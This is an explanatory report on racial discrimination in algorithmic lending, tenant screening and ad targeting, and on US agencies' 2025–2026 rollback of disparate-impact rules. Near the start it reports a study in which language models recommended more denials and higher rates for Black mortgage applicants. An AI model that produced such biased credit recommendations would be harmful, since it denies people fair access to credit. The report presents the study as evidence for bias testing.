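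Language models can react to an applicant's race if it appears in the file, which brings back a danger that ordinary underwriting software avoids. In 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University gave commercial models real mortgage applications, varying the stated race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. Telling the models to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in rates. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. A lender can easily repeat the test on the model it uses, and should also try names and addresses that suggest race without stating it.

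### What borrowers pay

Akselrod's 2021 claim that AI tools led lenders to overcharge people of colour "by millions" probably goes back to *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), which had circulated in draft since 2018. A 2019 news report on one draft had a headline very close to her wording, *Disparity in home lending costs minorities millions, researchers find*.

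Bartlett and colleagues compared borrowers who posed the same credit risk to the lender. When Fannie Mae or a government insurer takes on the default risk for a set price, credit risk gives the lender little reason to charge two similar borrowers different rates. In the 2019 draft, which covered nearly 7 million 30-year mortgages, Black and Latino borrowers paid almost 0.08 percentage points more in interest, at a total cost of $765 million a year. In the published version, the total was just over $450 million.

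The news report probably understates the cost to each household. It says a Black homeowner with a $429,000 mortgage would pay $640 more over the life of the loan, or about $20 a year. But at an interest rate of about 4%, an extra 0.08 percentage points on that mortgage costs about $20 a month, or roughly $7,000 over 30 years.

Akselrod was right about the millions, but the research does not support blaming AI tools for them, because none of the study's three versions found that online lenders overcharged minority borrowers by more than other lenders did. In the 2018 draft, minority borrowers paid an extra 5.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at online lenders and 5.6 at lenders overall, according to The MReport's *Are Algorithms Biased?* The 2019 draft found a gap about 40% smaller at online lenders. In the published version, the gaps were similar on loans sold to the government-sponsored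 companies, and online lenders had smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

The researchers classified lenders by whether borrowers could apply online, and conventional lenders also put most applications through underwriting software, so the comparison isn't really between AI and people. It would be more accurate for Akselrod to say that online lenders reproduced much of an existing racial gap in prices.

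Other economists question the size of the gap. Borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called discount points, for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that racial differences in discount points offset the differences in rates. Lenders offered everyone the same choices, and minority borrowers tended to choose higher rates and lower upfront costs. Using the 2018 and 2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

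By contrast, a study of 2020 data by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking regulator, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 6 basis points more on conventional loans to buy a home, and more in discount points as well, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*. The extra costs came to $1,583 for Black borrowers and $1,725 for Hispanic borrowers. A claimant should therefore compare the full price, including points, fees and any credit from the lender, because the interest rate alone could overstate or understate a disparity.

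The cause of any remaining gap matters legally. Nancy Wallace, one of Bartlett's co-authors, said that Black and Latino applicants were not getting offers from several lenders, and advised them to shop around. A pricing model could identify customers who are unlikely to compare offers and set higher prices for them, without using race. The lender would then have to persuade a court that charging people more for not comparing offers is a legitimate interest under fair lending law.

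### Searching for a fairer model

A lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative by training many versions of its model with different inputs and settings. It tests each version on applications that it did not use for training, and records how well the version predicts default and how much approval rates differ between groups. The ACLU says in its memo that lenders can sometimes find fairer models this way "without significant loss of overall model quality", and asks them to actively look for such models.

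The best-known public example is Upstart, an online lender whose model uses information about education and employment. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart would charge a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, more for a loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

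The monitor estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses and compared outcomes by race. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants. It also found an alternative model that narrowed this gap but was slightly less accurate. The monitor's final report, in 2024, recorded an impasse over whether Upstart should have to adopt such a model. Those involved had the same test results but could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

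Courts will probably face the same question at step three. Measuring how much a model's accuracy varies across samples of borrowers would help answer it. If the lender's model does better on some samples and the alternative does better on others, the lender has little basis for calling the alternative worse. If the alternative is consistently less accurate, the parties should estimate the extra losses in dollars and compare them with the number of additional people who would get loans.

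Akselrod's article on auditing algorithms, which her ACLU page lists under November 20, 2023, is about hiring, not credit. Creators also syndicated it as *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing Is Key to Protecting Civil Rights* (2023). She tells employers to avoid tools with a high risk of discrimination altogether, such as personality assessments and AI-analysed interviews, and calls auditing "one critical step" for employers that use or are considering other tools. By the same reasoning, a lender should ask whether it needs a questionable input, such as the applicant's college, before testing how much harm the input does.

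The 2021 memo from the ACLU and its partners is more specific about lending. It asks for:

- testing during the design of a model as well as during its use
- an assessor who is independent within the institution or comes from outside it
- analysis of what actually happened to applicants, not just of the data used to build the model
- records of the data and code that are complete enough for a regulator to check the work.

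The Upstart review met the demand for an outside assessor and published its findings, which is rare. But the monitor had no power to make Upstart change its model. The memo calls on lenders to adopt fairer models "where feasible" but does not say how much accuracy they must give up, and the parties in the Upstart case disagreed about what was feasible.

### Who sees the offer

All of these tests miss people who never apply because they never saw an ad. On Facebook, an advertiser could exclude people by age, sex or zip code. It could also give Facebook a list of its customers and ask for an audience that resembled them. Even if the advertiser chose a broad audience, the ad could still reach a skewed one, because Facebook's software selected who in that audience saw it.

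In a 2019 settlement with the ACLU, one of five worth nearly $5 million in total, Facebook agreed to change how it handled ads for jobs, housing and credit (Axios, *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads*, 2019). In their January 2022 article, Morris and Akselrod called such "digital redlining" the "new frontier of discrimination". The term comes from redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black and immigrant neighbourhoods.

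The Justice Department addressed the other two problems in a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, which it settled in June 2022. It alleged that Meta had engaged in disparate treatment by designing algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and that the algorithms had a disparate impact because they affected groups differently. Meta agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audience, its tool for finding similar audiences, for housing ads. It denied wrongdoing but said it would also withdraw the tool for job and credit ads, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022).

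Meta also had to build a system to narrow the difference between the audience an advertiser chose and the people who saw the ad. It launched this Variance Reduction System for housing in January 2023 and planned to extend it to credit and jobs later that year, according to NAR Focus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023). Because the system starts from the advertiser's chosen audience, it can work perfectly and still show a lender's ad to an audience that is 70% men if the lender chose an audience that is 30% women. Someone auditing credit ads therefore needs to check both how the advertiser chose the audience and how Meta delivered the ad.

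The ACLU also filed briefs supporting people who sued over ads they had not seen. These are the organisation's filings, not articles by Akselrod. The cases turned largely on whether the plaintiffs could sue at all:

- In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto*, an older woman sued property companies that had allegedly kept housing ads from older Facebook users. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case because she had not shown a personal injury that would entitle her to sue.
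- In *Vargas v. Facebook*, prospective tenants said the platform had kept housing ads from them because of race, sex and other characteristics. The ACLU and three other organisations filed a brief on January 26, 2022, according to the ACLU's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc*. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the case. It also held that Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what others post, did not bar the claims at that stage.
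- In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a woman said that Facebook had withheld insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. A California appeals court revived her claim under state civil rights law in September 2023 and also rejected the Section 230 defence at that stage.

The appeals courts in *Vargas* and *Liapes* did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated, and none of the three cases was about credit. A borrower with a similar complaint would also have to deal with the CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B, which narrowed the regulation's rule against discouraging applicants. One plaintiff in *Vargas* searched for housing alongside a white friend who used the same criteria and saw more ads. A would-be borrower could still run the same comparison for loan offers and keep screenshots.

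## Asking HUD, the CFPB and the FTC to enforce the law

Most tenants and borrowers never suspect that a score or an ad audience put them at a disadvantage, so few will run their own comparison. In July 2021, the ACLU and its allies therefore asked federal agencies to look for this kind of discrimination. By the end of 2024, the agencies had done part of what the groups asked, but they have since reversed much of that work.

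### The requests of July 2021

Akselrod's article announced a package that included memos on housing and financial services, and a response to financial regulators' questions about banks' use of AI. Seven organisations, including the ACLU, sent the housing memo, *Addressing Technology’s Role in Housing Discrimination* (2021), to HUD, the CFPB, the FTC and the Justice Department. The memo does not name Akselrod.

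The coalition argued that people often cannot find out how a tenant score or an ad system affected them, so HUD "cannot rely on individual complaints alone". An agency can run matched test applications through a system or demand a company's data, but a rejected tenant can seldom do either.

| What the coalition asked for | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| HUD and its partners test housing technology and publish the methods and results | No sign of a regular testing programme |
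| HUD explains when online advertising breaks fair housing law | Done, in guidance of spring 2024 |
| HUD extends its guidance on criminal records to eviction and credit records | Largely done, in separate guidance of spring 2024 on tenant screening, including screening by AI |
| HUD tells local governments how to deal with screening and surveillance technology | Not done; HUD proposed a wider rule on local fair housing duties in 2023 but never finished it |
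| The CFPB and FTC tell screening companies which practices break credit-reporting law | Mostly done, in CFPB opinions of 2021 (matching by name alone) and 2024 (sealed records and missing outcomes) |
| The FTC orders screening companies to explain how they work | Not done; the FTC and CFPB asked for voluntary comments in 2023 |
| HUD and the Justice Department bring cases about housing technology | Partly done, through the Meta lawsuit and the brief in *Louis v. SafeRent* |

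Most of this progress came through guidance, which a new administration can withdraw quickly. The CFPB withdrew both of its opinions in May 2025. The Fair Credit Reporting Act did not change, so a company that matches court records by name alone can still be liable. But a claimant can no longer cite a current CFPB opinion in support.

HUD withdrew several documents in September 2025. The ACLU and Impact Fund say these included guidance on criminal records, source-of-income discrimination and digital advertising. HUD said the documents were inconsistent with the text of the Fair Housing Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The ACLU and Impact Fund do not mention the 2024 tenant screening guidance, so its status is less clear. Anyone citing that guidance should first check HUD's withdrawal notice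 of September 17, 2025.

The coalition also asked for a stricter standard than the one in HUD's rule. Landlords would have to show that any screening based on eviction or credit records was "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". The phrase "narrowly tailored" comes from constitutional law and would in effect require the landlord to rule out better alternatives, whereas HUD's rule requires the claimant to show that one exists.

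### HUD's disparate-impact rule

HUD had treated disparate impact as unlawful for about two decades before it wrote the three-step test into a rule in 2013. In *Inclusive Communities*, decided two years later, a Dallas non-profit had accused Texas of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It relied partly on the Act's ban on making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which it read as covering results as well as motives. It also noted that appeals courts were already allowing these claims when Congress amended the Act in 1988, and that Congress had not barred them.

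The Court also held that a statistical gap is not enough unless the claimant can identify a policy that caused it. The Dallas non-profit later lost its case because it did not identify one.

HUD then tried to narrow its rule. A 2019 draft would have given landlords and lenders a defence if a recognised outside company had produced their algorithm, which would have protected most users of commercial scores. In the final 2020 version, HUD replaced that defence with a different one for predictive models. Three lawsuits challenged the rule, and the ACLU represented two fair housing organisations in one of them. In another, a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, finding that no court decision supported its main provisions.

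HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. A federal trial court rejected a challenge to that rule the same year, but the losing side appealed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) suggests that another court could still find the rule inconsistent with *Inclusive Communities*.

The current reversal began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In it, Trump argued that such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes. Akselrod's article on the administration's AI policy came out before the order, in February, so the Regulation B comment she signed in December is a better guide to her view of what followed.

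HUD sent the White House a draft final rule in August 2025, and on January 14, 2026 published its proposal to delete the test. HUD gave three main reasons besides deregulation in general:

- The executive order told agencies to review their disparate-impact rules.
- Court decisions continue to develop, so the rule is not an up-to-date account of the law.
- Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

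The third reason shows that HUD's rule carries less weight than it used to, but not that HUD should have no rule. The ACLU and Impact Fund point out that HUD has kept publishing its interpretations of other laws since *Loper Bright*. On the second reason, HUD did not identify any housing decision that conflicts with its test. It also wrongly described its past rules as presuming discrimination from "any variance in outcomes". The first step also requires proof of what caused the disparity.

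The ACLU and Impact Fund also overreach in places. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in which a mortgage lender asked whether *Inclusive Communities* had become unworkable. The two groups take this as a sign that the lower courts' approach "raises no major concerns". The Court turns down most appeals without giving reasons, so the refusal is weak evidence of what the justices think.

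### What a complainant loses at HUD

HUD claims that deleting the rule "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". This is partly true, because HUD does not call disparate-impact claims invalid and would leave their scope to the courts, as Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes. But a few days after the proposal appeared, HUD Secretary Scott Turner wrote that it was meant "to end the agency's use of disparate-impact theory". Tenants could still bring these claims in court, but could expect little help from HUD.

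The ACLU and Impact Fund's best argument is about HUD's help with evidence. HUD investigators can interview witnesses, inspect buildings and collect records before anyone has filed a lawsuit. HUD can also clean the data, test it statistically and map the results, which matters particularly for screening scores because someone often has to estimate applicants' race. Without HUD, the complainant has to sue to get the records and then pay a statistician. The landlord will probably hire one too, so losing HUD's help could raise costs for both sides. The ACLU and Impact Fund do not estimate those costs or say how many complainants HUD had helped this way.

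Much of this help disappeared before HUD proposed to delete the rule. A memo of September 16, 2025 told HUD's fair housing staff to concentrate on cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination. It listed "screening for felony convictions" among the theories it called novel and tenuous. In October HUD laid off hundreds of employees, many of them in the fair housing office. Keeping the rule would preserve a useful legal standard but would not bring back the staff who used to apply it.

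Opposition to the proposal extended beyond civil rights groups. NAR (2026), the estate agents' association, told HUD that disparate impact was settled law and could protect property rights against discriminatory local government policies. HUD received more than 1,400 comments, according to *Memo to Members*, a newsletter from the low-income housing group NLIHC.

HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026. Until it does, claimants can still cite section 100.500 in court. If HUD deletes the section, they will have to rely on appeals court decisions that adopted a similar order of proof, and the details may vary by region.

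### The CFPB and Regulation B

The CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025. In a comment Akselrod signed the following month, the Lawyers' Committee and ACLU rely mainly on what Congress intended. They quote congressional committee reports from the 1970s that say courts are "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The reports cite *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment. The Federal Reserve followed those reports when it wrote the effects test into its rules.

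The CFPB bases its argument on ECOA's wording. Federal employment law prohibits some practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act has its "otherwise" clause. The Supreme Court has treated both phrases as signs that Congress cared about results. ECOA has no such phrase and makes it unlawful for a creditor "to discriminate against any applicant" on the listed grounds. A federal appeals court noted this difference in *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006) but did not decide whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and neither has the Supreme Court.

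The Lawyers' Committee and ACLU reply that *Inclusive Communities* also considered a law's purpose, its history and how agencies had read it. That is correct, but the Court started from results-oriented wording, and the comment does not address the absence of such wording from ECOA. The congressional committee reports are strong evidence of what their authors expected, but a judge who gives priority to the text may still find them insufficient.

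In the comment, the Lawyers' Committee and ACLU also argue that borrowers need the effects test because they rarely see how a lender reached its decision, several companies may be involved, and a model can perpetuate old discrimination without anyone intending it. The CFPB answered that ECOA would still protect borrowers from disparate treatment. The groups are right that this protection does little for someone who cannot see the model. However, the difficulty of proving intent is a better reason for Congress to clarify ECOA than for a court to read the effects test into it.

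The comment lists settlements with lenders, including $335 million from Countrywide in 2011, to show what disparate-impact liability has achieved. It does not identify which cases depended on disparate impact. One involved a Pennsylvania bank that allegedly refused to serve majority-Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, which sounds at least as much like disparate treatment. The list shows that federal enforcement can recover large sums, but not how much of that money was recovered because of disparate-impact liability.

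### Discouraging people from applying

The comment makes a stronger practical case about discouragement. ECOA protects "applicants", so someone a lender discourages from applying may have no claim under the statute's main prohibition. Regulation B had filled this gap since the 1970s by banning statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying. Regulators had interpreted "statements" to include conduct, such as choosing not to advertise in Black neighbourhoods.

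The CFPB proposed to limit the ban to words and images that the lender knew or should have known would discourage someone. It also proposed to say that encouraging one group "cannot discourage" people outside the intended audience. The Lawyers' Committee and ACLU object that a lender could then use targeting tools to remove Black people or women from an ad's audience, as long as the ad itself was inoffensive. They are right that online targeting makes the CFPB's assumption doubtful, because people can see a billboard meant for someone else but will never receive an online ad that excludes them.

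The comment's main example of past enforcement is Townstone, a Chicago mortgage lender whose radio hosts disparaged majority-Black neighbourhoods. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB asked a court to cancel its settlement with Townstone, but the court refused. Two of the comment's footnotes about Townstone's statements cite the complaint against a different lender, Hudson City, so the citations in this part should be checked before reuse.

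The proposal also restricted special purpose credit programs, which ECOA allows lenders to design for groups that have had trouble getting credit. It would bar for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

### The final credit rule and the lawsuits

The CFPB's final rule was under White House review by April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Rule Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement Hits White House* (2026). It took effect on July 21. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the rule removes the effects test, narrows the ban on discouragement and prohibits certain special purpose credit programs. On all three subjects, the CFPB rejected the position Akselrod had signed.

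Two lawsuits challenge the rule, and the ACLU is not a named plaintiff in either. In the first, *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, the latest filing listed on the Alliance's *Blog & Resources* page is an amended complaint dated August 11, 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, represented by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center, filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29.

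A win in court would not necessarily settle what ECOA means. A court could throw out the rule because the CFPB explained it badly, without deciding whether the statute covers disparate impact. The CFPB could then reissue the rule with a better explanation.

### The FTC

In its 2021 housing memo, the coalition asked the FTC to use section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the agency order companies to answer written questions. The coalition wanted to know how screening companies obtain and match records and how they compile their scores. In 2023 the FTC and CFPB instead invited the public to comment. Companies could therefore choose what to reveal, whereas a section 6(b) order could have required them to hand over their confidential audits of scores.

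It is unclear whether the ACLU answered that inquiry or the FTC's 2022 inquiry into commercial surveillance, which also covered algorithmic discrimination. Attributing a position in either one to the ACLU or to Akselrod would require a signed filing from the public docket.

The FTC took some of the action the coalition wanted. In October 2023, it and the CFPB reached a $15 million settlement with TransUnion and its tenant screening subsidiary, partly over inaccurate eviction records. The coalition had also asked the FTC for guidance on which screening practices are unfair or deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC had begun to treat discrimination as an unfair practice in a 2022 case against Passport, a group of car dealers that allegedly charged Black and Latino customers more. The FTC is unlikely to use that theory for now, because Executive Order 14281 told it, HUD and the CFPB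 to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact.

### Routes that remain open

A tenant or borrower can sue without going to an agency first. The deadline is generally two years under the Fair Housing Act and five under ECOA, and both laws allow a successful plaintiff to recover legal fees. For mortgages, *Inclusive Communities* makes the Fair Housing Act the safer basis for a disparate-impact claim. A borrower suing over a credit card or car loan has to rely on ECOA or state law.

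Another obstacle is that ECOA protects a creditor who acts in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will probably invoke this protection for decisions made after July 21, 2026. Claimants can answer that a rule removing the effects test does not require anyone to use a discriminatory model, so using one is not "in conformity" with it. Until courts resolve the question, evidence about loans made before that date is especially valuable.

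Private claimants often depend on local fair housing organisations to investigate, and those organisations have lost capacity. Together with the Justice Department, they handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The Alliance says funding disruptions forced some groups to close temporarily and most to cut services, so the fall does not show that discrimination decreased. HUD also refused to give the Alliance its complaint data, for the first time since the annual reports began in 1996. The organisations got some relief in August 2026, when a federal judge found that HUD had failed to justify its overhaul of a fair housing grant programme (Williams, *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants*, 2026).

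State attorneys general can replace some of the lost federal enforcement. In September 2026, fourteen of them issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing and lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). The Massachusetts attorney general had already challenged a lending model, reaching a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. She alleged that the model harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. An attorney general can demand documents before suing, which avoids the problem the 2021 coalition identified.

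State law can also simplify a claim. Many states prohibit landlords from discriminating against people who pay with housing vouchers, so a tenant there may be able to challenge a score that ignores vouchers without proving a racial disparity. Protection varies widely between states. Executive Order 14281 directed the US Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court that federal law overrides it.
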